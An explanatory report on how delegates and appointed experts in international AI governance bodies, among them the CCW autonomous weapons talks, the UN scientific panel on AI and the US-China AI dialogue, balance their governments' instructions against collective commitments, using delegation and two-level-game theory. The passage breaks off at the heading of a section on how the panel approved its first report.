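# How national representatives on international AI bodies weigh their governments' instructions against collective commitments

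## Who sits on international AI bodies, and for whom do they speak?

Governments send diplomats and officials to international artificial intelligence (AI) bodies to speak for the state. They also put forward scientists, engineers or lawyers who are supposed to give their own judgement. The two groups are easy to confuse because members of both are often called "experts".

Two UN bodies illustrate the contrast. The first is a group in Geneva where parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting particular weapons, have been discussing lethal autonomous weapon systems. These weapons can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. On 4 September 2026, hours before the group adopted its final report, Turkey's representative delivered a prepared statement, according to a machine transcript published by the UN. The representative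 said Turkey was ready to join consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and that the word "must" referred only to obligations a state already had. The representative also repeated Turkey's position that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument, and asked the chair to put all of this on the record.

The second body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created it with 40 members "serving in their personal capacity". A member who relayed a government's conditions for accepting a scientific finding would be stepping outside that role, although governments and observers dispute how independent such members are in practice.

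Most international AI bodies are only a few years old, and researchers have measured little of what happens inside them. Much of the evidence on how delegates behave therefore comes from older institutions, such as the Council of the EU, the International Court of Justice and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The concepts below also come from other fields, mainly the study of parliaments and firms.

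### Delegates and trustees

An *instruction* is what a government tells its delegate to say, accept, refuse or refer home. A foreign ministry might write: "Support the draft, refuse any duty to share source code, and send us any new definition before you respond." An *instructed delegate* speaks and votes for the government and is expected to follow its instructions. Governments rarely publish these instructions, so outsiders have to infer them from what delegates do. For example, when the chair of the autonomous weapons talks circulated a revised draft, the Swiss representative promised to "consult further" before giving a more definitive position, according to the transcripts of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The representative did not say with whom. This most likely meant officials in the capital, but it could have meant friendly delegations.

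A *trustee* is a representative who is expected to use his or her own judgement rather than follow orders. Judges of the International Court of Justice are an example, since they declare on taking office that they will act impartially. *Personal capacity* is a narrower, legal term for the status of a member who represents no government, even if a government nominated him or her. A university professor whom a ministry proposes for the UN panel has this status from the day of appointment. Members' conduct may not match their formal status, however. A member with a personal mandate may still consult the ministry every day, and a diplomat from a small foreign service may receive so little instruction that he or she is in effect a trustee.

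The classic defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's speech to the electors of Bristol in November 1774. The city had just elected him to the British Parliament together with Henry Cruger, who accepted that voters could instruct their member. Burke disagreed, telling the electors that he owed them his judgement as well as his industry, and that he would betray them if he gave up that judgement for their opinion. His reason was that Parliament was not "a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests" but the deliberative assembly of one nation, with one interest.

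Burke's case for independent judgement depends on an interest that members share, and he assumed that ambassadors act for separate interests. This limits how far his speech applies to international bodies. Members of a panel that assesses scientific evidence may well share an interest, but states that build autonomous weapons and states that fear them do so only in part when they negotiate.

Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that the debate over whether representatives should follow instructions or their own judgement has lasted so long because each side is right about part of what "representation" means. Someone who regularly acts against the wishes of the people represented, and cannot explain why, does not represent them. Neither does a mere messenger, who is not acting for anyone in a meaningful sense. For Pitkin, a representative must act in the interest of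 the represented and be responsive to them. Within those limits, representatives have more reason to use their own judgement on questions that expertise can answer, and more reason to follow instructions on questions of preference or value.

AI bodies handle largely technical questions, such as how to get a model to show its full ability in a test, as well as questions that are not, such as whether to prohibit weapons that target people. Pitkin wrote mainly about legislatures, so applying her work here requires one adjustment. Voters speak every few years and in general terms, whereas a foreign ministry can send its representative a new order partway through a meeting.

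### Principals and agents

A *principal* delegates a task to an *agent*, who has their own interests and information. For example, a homeowner selling a house wants the best price, while the estate agent also wants a quick sale and knows the market better. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), edited by Darren Hawkins, David Lake, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney, applies this account to governments and the organisations they create. It defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, which the principal can take back. The agent may do less work than the principal wants or pull the outcome towards their own preferences. Principals respond by writing detailed rules, screening candidates, demanding reports and threatening sanctions. Each of these measures has drawbacks, and a principal who controls an expert too closely loses the benefit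 of hiring one.

The founding resolution of the UN scientific panel fits this account closely. The UN General Assembly limited the grant in time, with three-year terms and a possible decision on the panel's continuation at its eighty-second session. It limited the scope to non-military AI and to one annual summary report, with thematic briefs if needed, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". To screen members, the resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and bars UN employees. To monitor the panel, it requires the co-chairs to hold a dialogue with the Assembly up to twice a year. A panel member's principal is therefore the Assembly as a whole, not the member's home government. This distinction can be less clear during selection, because the Secretary-General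 must give "due consideration" to member states' nominations when drawing up the list.

Instructed delegates answer to a home ministry, and sometimes to other states as well. At the opening of the last session on autonomous weapons, Brazil's representative spoke for 39 parties and Algeria's for the African states in the treaty, as the United Nations transcript shows. South Africa's delegate endorsed the Algerian statement and then asked, for South Africa alone, to insert the word "positively" before "identify" in the description of the weapons. The chair, a Dutch ambassador, was using powers that all the parties had given him.

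In "Agents or Trustees?" (2008), Karen Alter argued that the principal-agent account fits international judges poorly. States choose judges for their reputation and give them authority so that the losing side will accept the ruling, which weakens any threat by states to change the judges' mandate. The same objection may apply to scientific panels, whose reports are of little use if readers believe that governments dictated them. But members of the UN panel serve three-year terms, which leaves them more exposed to pressure from their principal than judges at the International Court of Justice, who serve nine-year terms.

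### Voting, signing and ratifying

How much a government's instruction matters depends on what a single objection can do. Under *consensus*, a body adopts a text without a vote when no participant formally objects. The autonomous weapons group's terms require it to conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus (United Nations, 2022), so any party can block the report. Delegations can join a consensus even if they would have preferred a different text. South Korea's delegate, for example, was ready to accept the chair's text despite preferring something else on some points.

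*Unanimity* requires every member to vote in favour, or at least not against. The Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states meet, uses this rule to harmonise taxes, and an abstention does not block the decision. A *qualified majority* is a required share of votes above one half, sometimes weighted by population or contribution. For most EU legislation, it means 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

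Delegates also weigh any text against the *default outcome*, which is what happens if the body decides nothing. If the autonomous weapons group had failed to agree in September 2026, its mandate would have run out with no agreed text for the treaty's review conference in November, and existing law would have stayed the same. Governments that want a new treaty would have lost three years of work, but those content with existing law would have lost little, so they could hold out for their preferred wording.

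A state can agree to a text without making a *binding commitment*, which is an obligation it owes under international law. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI safety summit in 2023, is a political declaration and creates no such obligations. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, does create them for its parties.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) separates agreeing on a treaty's text from being bound by it. States first adopt the text, which at a large conference requires a two-thirds vote unless they choose another rule. A state that voted in favour need not sign. A delegate usually needs formal authority, known as full powers, to sign. If the treaty requires ratification, signing obliges the state only to refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose in the meantime. *Ratification* is the act by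 which a state accepts the treaty as binding, often with parliament's approval. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate refused consent to ratification in 1999.

This gap lets governments reconsider what their delegates have conceded, so a sensible delegate considers what people at home will accept. Robert Putnam, in "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" (1988), named this limit the *win-set*, meaning all the agreements that a government could get accepted at home. If a parliament would approve voluntary testing of AI models or mandatory incident reports, but would never allow foreign inspectors into a domestic laboratory, the win-set includes the first two and excludes inspection.

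Delegates should have more room when a text is not binding. Portugal's representative argued this in Geneva, saying that everyone could be flexible because the group was not negotiating a treaty, but the argument did not persuade everyone. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told the group that he had removed one paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which they read as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties.

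### The main bodies in late 2026

A body's name is an unreliable guide to who sits on it. The autonomous weapons body is officially a "Group of Governmental Experts", but UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, describes it as a group "of the High Contracting Parties", meaning the states that have joined the treaty. Its members are state delegations, some of which include technical specialists. Governments also nominated members of the expert advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Those members only advise, while Bengio and the independent writers decide what the report contains.

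The network of AI safety institutes falls somewhere in between. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations", and they are institutes or offices with a government mandate. Their staff are public employees who do not usually negotiate for the state. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain also became its coordinator. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the network's first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks and making test results comparable.

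Membership is a political decision, and states without a seat have no delegate to instruct. Germany and Italy had signed the statement from which the international network of AI safety institutes grew and were potential members, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that two US cabinet secretaries then confirmed Kenya as the final member at that stage. Kenya is the only African member, and Latin America has none. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that this is part of a wider pattern, in which richer countries' governance frameworks gain momentum without most of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania.

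| Body | Who names the members | In what capacity they sit | How the body decides | Does its output bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | UN General Assembly, from a list by the Secretary-General | Personal capacity | No voting rule in the founding resolution | No |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments and other participants choose their own speakers | For their state or organisation | No voting rule; two co-chairs draft a summary | No |
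| Expert advisory panel, International AI Safety Report | About 30 governments, plus the EU, the OECD and the UN | Nominated experts, as advisers | Chair and writers settle the text | No |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Ten members, each a public institute or office | Technical staff of those institutes | Agreement among the institutes | No; best-practice guidance |
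| EU AI Board | Each member state, one representative for three years | National representative | Sets its own rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority | No; advice and opinions |
| Council of Europe Committee on AI, and the Conference of the Parties created by its convention | Governments | National representatives | The committee drafted; the Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty text | The convention binds states that ratify it |
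| CCW group on autonomous weapons | Governments | State representatives | Consensus | No |
| OECD Council and its AI working party | Member governments | National delegates | Mutual agreement in the Council | The AI principles do not; Council "decisions" do |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI (JTC 1/SC 42) | National standards bodies | National bodies vote; working-group experts sit in a personal capacity | Draft standards need two-thirds of participating members' votes, with at most a quarter of all votes against | No; voluntary standards |

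None of the nine bodies can impose a legal duty on an unwilling state by its own vote. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) similarly describes the international commitments as soft law, over which states keep the decisive say even when companies and civil society are present. Natorski relied on public documents and on attending UN and other meetings until mid-2025. This method is better suited to finding who formally decides than who supplied the wording.

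Governments consent to binding rules in different ways. Under the OECD's founding convention, a decision requires the mutual agreement of all members, but a member that abstains is not bound and cannot block the others. The Council of Europe's AI convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and binds only the states that ratify it. But an amendment takes effect only when all parties have accepted it.

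Technical standards are a partial exception. A national standards body can be outvoted in the ISO/IEC committee, and the resulting standard, though voluntary, may still gain legal weight in its country. This is because World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards. The EU is a clearer exception. Its AI Board only advises, but the Council could adopt the AI Act by qualified majority, so the Act could bind a government even if its minister voted against it.

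## How are a delegate's instructions made, and how much freedom do they leave?

Several ministries have usually reviewed the position that a delegate reads out. Suppose an international group proposes requiring developers to report serious AI incidents to a shared register within 72 hours. The lead ministry, perhaps the foreign or digital ministry, writes the first draft. Its officials like the register but want reporting to stay voluntary. They send the draft for clearance to other departments, which approve it or ask for changes. The defence ministry asks to exclude military systems, and the justice ministry checks the proposal against privacy law. AI companies complain to the economics ministry that 72 hours is too short to find out what went wrong, while a legislator demands that reporting be mandatory.

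The resulting instruction might read: "Support the register. Accept no reporting on military systems. Seek voluntary reporting. If we are isolated, accept a duty to report deaths, with at least 15 days to do it. Refer anything else home." The exclusion of military systems is a *red line*, on which the delegate may not give way. The duty to report deaths is a *fallback*, which the delegate may accept if the first position fails. During the negotiations, the delegate reports home on who is resisting and why. If the chair proposes a limit of ten days, which is less than the instruction allows, the delegate asks for new instructions. The departments that cleared the original instruction must also clear the change, sometimes overnight.

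In the United States, officials need formal authority under the State Department's Circular 175 procedure before they negotiate or conclude a binding agreement. The department's lawyers and other interested agencies review the request. Officials don't need this authority for a political declaration, so they can change their position on one faster.

The ministry formally in charge of a policy may not control its content. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on exports of AI processors and on Chinese companies' remote access to them. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had faulted Commerce for leaving a company off a trade blacklist. When an interviewer asked whether the cabinet disagreed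 over China, he answered that its members were all "committed to following President Trump's instructions". The rule was domestic, but a US delegate discussing chips abroad would need a position from the same departments.

### Provisional agreement, silence and blocs

A delegate whose instructions specify 15 days can respond to a proposal of 10 by agreeing *ad referendum*, meaning subject to approval at home. The chair can then move on, though other delegations may hold back their own concessions until the delegate's government answers. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also allows a delegate to sign a treaty on this basis, and the signature becomes full only if the state confirms it.

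Under a *silence procedure*, the chair circulates a text with a deadline and treats it as adopted unless someone objects in time. The UN General Assembly used this procedure in 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates from meeting, and gave them at least 72 hours. A large foreign ministry can consult its departments in that time, but silence from a small one may mean either that officials agree or that nobody has read the text. Both count as consent, so a missing instruction has the same effect as an instruction to accept.

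Many delegates also negotiate inside a bloc before they meet anyone else. EU member states coordinate their positions at the UN, and they cannot negotiate separately on matters where the EU has exclusive competence. For some treaties, the Council of the EU authorizes the European Commission to negotiate for the EU, as it did for the Council of Europe's AI convention. The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, seeks a common position by consensus, and the country that chairs it then speaks for the group.

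A bloc gives a small state more influence and spares its ministry some drafting. But the bloc's spokesperson has little room to improvise, because a concession may need the approval of dozens of governments. Members can also be bound by a compromise that none of them would have written. A member that departs from the bloc's position can use its own wording but may lose the bloc's support on the next issue.

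### Putnam's two-level game

The need for approval at home affects bargaining long before a parliament votes. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a *two-level game*, in which negotiators try to reach a tentative agreement with each other at one level and each negotiator's constituents decide whether to ratify it at the other. A deal is possible only if it falls inside both sides' win-sets, the sets of agreements their constituents would ratify. Putnam used "ratify" broadly, to cover any decision at home needed to endorse or implement a deal. His examples include the Japanese military's role in approving the London Naval Treaty of 1930, and labour unions that refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund. By the same logic, an agreement to test AI models could fail because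 the companies that own the models would not give testers access.

Suppose two states are negotiating limits on AI training. On a scale from 0 to 10, 0 means no limits, 5 means that developers must notify both governments of very large training runs, and 10 means that no such run may start without both governments' approval. State A hosts large AI companies and prefers a low number. Its legislature would still ratify anything from 0 to 6, because B's companies would face the same limits. State B prefers a high number, and its legislature would ratify anything from 4 to 10. These ranges, called win-sets, overlap from 4 to 6. If the negotiators split the difference, they settle on 5.

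Now A's legislature resolves to reject anything above 4.5. The overlap shrinks to 4 to 4.5, and the midpoint falls to 4.25, which is closer to what A wanted. The table also covers the cases in which B's legislature rejects anything below 5, with or without A's limit.

| Who narrows the win-set | A would ratify | B would ratify | Overlap | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 to 6 | 4 to 10 | 4 to 6 | 5 |
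| A only | 0 to 4.5 | 4 to 10 | 4 to 4.5 | 4.25 |
| B only | 0 to 6 | 5 to 10 | 5 to 6 | 5.5 |
| Both | 0 to 4.5 | 5 to 10 | None | No agreement |

The example assumes the midpoint for simplicity. A more patient or more powerful state could pull the result towards its own end of the overlap. The bounds of a win-set can also move, because legislators compare a deal with what would happen without one. After a serious AI accident, A's legislature might decide that having no limits was the greater danger, and accept 7.

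Negotiators may also misjudge what their legislatures will accept. Putnam distinguished *voluntary defection*, when a government breaks a promise it could keep, from *involuntary defection*, when a negotiator cannot deliver because ratification fails. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price method of valuing imports, but Congress did not approve the change. The other side may find it hard to tell the two apart, and a government that has changed its mind has a reason to blame its legislature.

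A single scale also leaves out trades across issues. Putnam's main case was the 1978 summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised to seek 7 per cent growth, and the United States committed to decontrolling domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments carried out almost all of the package. Putnam argued that without the summit they would very probably not have adopted these policies, at least on that scale and at that time, though he acknowledged that this is hard to establish.

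None of the three governments was united before the summit. Officials in the German Chancellor's Office wanted a stimulus but could not overcome the Finance Ministry, and Chancellor Helmut Schmidt let other leaders push him into a policy he privately favoured. American negotiators sometimes invited foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports. A commitment that exceeds a delegate's instructions can therefore look like disloyalty to one ministry and a victory to another. The same could happen with AI if, for example, a science ministry wanted mandatory testing and an economics ministry had blocked it. Putnam's evidence came from case histories, mostly of economic bargaining, and nobody has systematically tested his model on AI negotiations.

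### When tied hands help

State A did better in the example because its negotiator could truthfully say that the legislature would accept no more. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator's power often rests on a visible inability to make concessions. Putnam recounts that during the Panama Canal negotiations, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty, a claim Panama could check against the US Constitution.

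A confidential instruction is less persuasive, because the other side cannot tell a real limit from a bluff. Putnam quotes a British diplomat who called complaining about constraints at home "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". To make its limits credible, a government can pass a law, obtain a parliamentary resolution or send a delegate known for stubbornness. The other side can respond by refusing to start until the negotiator has obtained more flexibility at home.

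This advantage disappears when both sides restrict their negotiators. In the last row of the table, each legislature has set a limit that would have improved its own side's deal if the other side had stayed flexible, but together the two limits leave no deal that both would accept. Schelling warned that such commitments risk stalemate or breakdown. According to Putnam, Britain and Argentina negotiated several tentative agreements over the Falklands before the 1982 war, but each failed because of politics in one capital or the other.

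### Delegates with vague instructions, or none

Many UN delegates receive too little instruction, unlike Schelling's negotiator, whose orders are too strict. Diana Panke, who surveyed and interviewed diplomats for *Unequal Actors in Equalising Institutions* (2013), linked missed votes in the General Assembly to scarce staff and to subjects that mattered little to the state. A ministry with few officials is slow to form positions on dozens of subjects, which can leave its delegates with little to argue for. A delegate without a position is in effect a trustee, but may miss the vote because of another meeting.

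Vlcek (2023), in *Who cares about the UN General Assembly?*, studied the size of national delegations from 1993 to 2016. States may formally send up to five representatives, but most send more, and delegations have grown over time. The United States and Russia send the largest, and Sweden, Finland, Norway and Switzerland also send large ones for countries of their size. The workload has grown too, from 120 agenda items in 1946 to 335 in 2016. Vlcek notes that several meetings often run at once and that last-minute bargaining can go on into the night, so small delegations cannot attend every meeting. Even a large delegation may lack clear instructions from its government.

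A delegate's absence from a vote can also be deliberate. Israel skipped the General Assembly's March 2014 vote on Crimea, in which its closest ally, the United States, wanted support against Russia. Israeli officials blamed a strike at the foreign ministry, but the absence also let Israel avoid offending either power. Counts of missed votes therefore overstate how often delegates lack instructions.

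Diplomats do not seem to regard distance from the capital as an advantage. *Soft Power in the UN* (2024), published by Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, draws on interviews with members of permanent missions about how countries gain influence. Common themes included alignment with the capital, working through coalitions, setting priorities, taking the lead and having good staff. The interviewees may have been reluctant to tell outsiders that they improvise. But their answer makes sense, because other delegations have little reason to bargain with someone whose government may disown the result.

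Delegates probably have more freedom on technical subjects. A foreign ministry can easily instruct its delegate to oppose a ban, but it may have nobody who can judge whether a proposed definition of "AI incident" would cover a failed software update. The delegation's specialist then effectively writes the instruction and sends it home for approval. Expertise is even scarcer in poorer countries. Okolo and Raji report that skilled researchers leave for better-paid work abroad, and count about 13 African countries with national AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025. Delegates from the rest of the continent have no national document to consult, although they can draw on the African Union's 2024 continental strategy.

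Security stakes should instead reduce a delegate's freedom. When a text touches on weapons, intelligence or advanced chips, defence ministries and leaders' offices take part in the clearance, and each can add a red line. This may be why Turkey's representative brought a prepared statement to the autonomous weapons talks. Both expectations follow from the general theory of delegation, but nobody has measured how much freedom delegates to AI bodies have. Many AI subjects are both technical and sensitive, so the two effects can work against each other.

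### New American instructions in the same forums

A change of president shows how much depends on the instruction, because the forum and often the career staff stay the same. Under President Joe Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, accepting with the other signatories that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Natorski). It also signed the leaders' declaration at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and three weeks later the United States refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit.

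| Summit | Main text | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' Seoul Declaration | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |

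The United States refused to sign the statement at the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. A year later, the same administration signed the New Delhi declaration, a broad text built around voluntary cooperation, even though the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The change of president therefore explains only part of the refusal in Paris, and the wording also mattered. Britain refused to sign in Paris too, complaining that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and contained too little about national security.

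The change is clearer in the UN General Assembly. In March 2024 the United States led the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which members adopted without a vote. In February 2026 the United States was one of two states to vote against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel.

The United States kept its seat in the network of AI safety institutes but changed its representatives' task. It hosted the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, as the network's first chair. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The center's staff can still compare testing methods with colleagues abroad, but they now have an instruction that conflicts with any proposal by those colleagues to make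 a method mandatory.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

While the Trump administration resisted global rules, it opened direct talks with China. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September to discuss trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Within a week, during Xi's state visit, the two governments agreed to establish the dialogue, hold the next round in November and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

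China and the United States date their first AI dialogue differently. China's commerce ministry said it took place in September, during the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that the US administration described the November talks as inaugural and called the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. China's foreign ministry also repeated that the UN should have the central role in AI governance. Each government could thus join the dialogue without withdrawing what its delegates say elsewhere.

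Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, the negotiators could trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another, as the leaders did in Bonn. They could also get stuck on the hardest subject. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom TAG24 quoted in May, suggested keeping chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that in November Bessent described the dialogue as taking place "at President Donald Trump's direction" and said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Unlike a diplomat in Geneva, Bessent can ask the president when he is unsure of his instructions, but Trump can also change them at any moment.

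The leaders went further on military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at least in the American account. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) printed both accounts. Neither government put the agreement into a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asked whether a commander could simply approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack, which Bessent had left open. An American or Chinese delegate to the autonomous weapons talks would need an answer from home before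 citing the agreement there.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the United States and China had confirmed 27 November for the next round of their AI dialogue and were settling its agenda and participants. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Exchanging testing practices commits neither government to anything. But to negotiate duties for developers, the American delegates would need an instruction that fits with Trump's declared opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", which VOA quoted from his remarks in Shenzhen.

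## Do experts appointed in a personal capacity act independently of their governments?

The United States voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI, yet two Americans sit on it, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado. The US government cannot recall them as it could a diplomat, because the General Assembly appointed them and they serve in a personal capacity.

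A government can influence experts without giving them orders. It may take part in choosing them, pay for their work, decide whether they get another term, or edit what they have written. Each kind of influence needs its own safeguard. A pledge to refuse instructions, for example, makes little difference if the government has nominated someone who already agrees with it.

### The dispute over the UN panel's design

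In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke writes that when governments negotiated the terms of the UN's AI panel in 2025, developing countries wanted a larger part in nominating the experts and a channel through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance. He says richer countries opposed any such channel. Oweke had represented the developing countries' bloc in the UN's AI negotiations. He describes the proposed link as "tenuous", but the richer countries may have seen it differently.

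There was a reasonable case for involving governments. Officials who have helped to shape a report will find it harder to dismiss, and a country with few AI researchers may otherwise have little say in what the panel studies. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had recommended that the UN produce scientific reports with member states deeply involved, and that a separate body assess the risks of advanced AI every year. It warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN could dilute the content on risks and still fail to gain political legitimacy. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, also wanted to combine scientific rigour with legitimacy. Their *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council of 40 states, an expert committee of 15 to 20 people and four expert working groups.

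The obvious objection to government oversight is that governments would be helping to supervise research into their own policies and industries. The richer countries largely got their way in the resolution of August 2025, which let governments nominate candidates but gave them no right to approve the panel's reports. According to Oweke, countries agreed more easily on keeping technology companies at a distance, because industry pays for so much AI research.

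The negotiators left out detailed rules of procedure because they could not agree on them. The AI panel's members therefore had to work out for themselves how to handle conflicts of interest, approve reports and settle disagreements. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the UN, a plenary of member states decides these matters.

The Assembly approved the proposed members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US representative, who had asked for a recorded vote, called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according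 to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

Britain voted for the panel but was uneasy about the missing rules. Its representative urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed.

### Choosing 40 people from 2,600

Candidates had from 25 September to 31 October 2025 to apply. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did so, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and about one in 65 got a place. The Secretary-General had to weigh expertise, range of disciplines, geography and gender as well as governments' nominations. Outsiders cannot tell from these criteria how much a nomination helped.

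China, Germany and the United States each have two members, the most the resolution allows, and 34 other countries have one. But the limit applies to nationality, and many researchers work abroad. The profiles in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show that at least ten of the 40 work mainly for American universities or American-owned companies. They include the members from Iran, Latvia, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, who all teach at universities in the United States. Four of the ten work for large technology companies: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce.

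Working abroad probably makes members more independent of their home governments, because those governments do not control their salaries or promotions. It may also leave them less familiar with conditions at home, and knowledge of those conditions is one reason for balancing nationalities.

Ukraine's representative supported the panel but abstained because of "serious reservations" about the expert Russia nominated, saying that he had close links with Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. The only Russian on the panel is Andrei Neznamov. He is managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, according to his UN profile, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

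The panel bars UN employees but not people who work for governments or state-owned companies. Among its members, Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu is a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Professors at public universities are state employees in many countries, so a rule against any connection with the state would exclude much of the world's expertise.

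A narrower test is whether a government could punish the member for a finding it disliked. A ministry can usually dismiss an adviser more easily than a tenured professor, and employees of state-owned companies fall somewhere in between. The resolution requires members to keep their disclosures of interests up to date but does not specify who should review the disclosures or which interests would disqualify someone.

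### Who pays, and who can end the work

Panel members are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. Most attended two or three meetings a week while writing their first report, so their employers were in effect subsidising the panel. A university may ask for nothing in return, but a company or state institution has a more direct interest in the panel's conclusions, and its employee knows this without being told.

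Voluntary contributions cover part of the panel's other costs. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic donor, for money and help in kind. The panel first met in person in Madrid in April 2026, after Spain offered to host the meeting. All three countries have nationals on the panel, though there is no sign that any of them asked for anything in return.

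In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the panel for naming its donors without giving the amounts or conditions, and for not publishing members' declarations of interest. They recommended pooled funding, so that nobody could link one government's money to a particular report. They noted that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while a standing committee reviews those of IPCC authors in confidence. Dignum did not oppose the idea of the panel, having served on the UN advisory body that proposed it.

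At a briefing for the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, co-chair Yoshua Bengio asked states to pay for further in-person meetings of the panel, according to a machine transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The panel is seeking money from governments that its findings may embarrass.

Reappointment is a less immediate source of pressure. The members' terms run until February 2029, and the resolution contains no procedure for a second term. As early as September 2027, however, the Assembly could decide whether to continue the panel. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, so governments will have it when they decide. Ending the panel would take a majority of the Assembly, so one annoyed government could not do it alone,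 but a large group might. Members who value the panel could therefore write more cautiously.

### How the panel approved its first report

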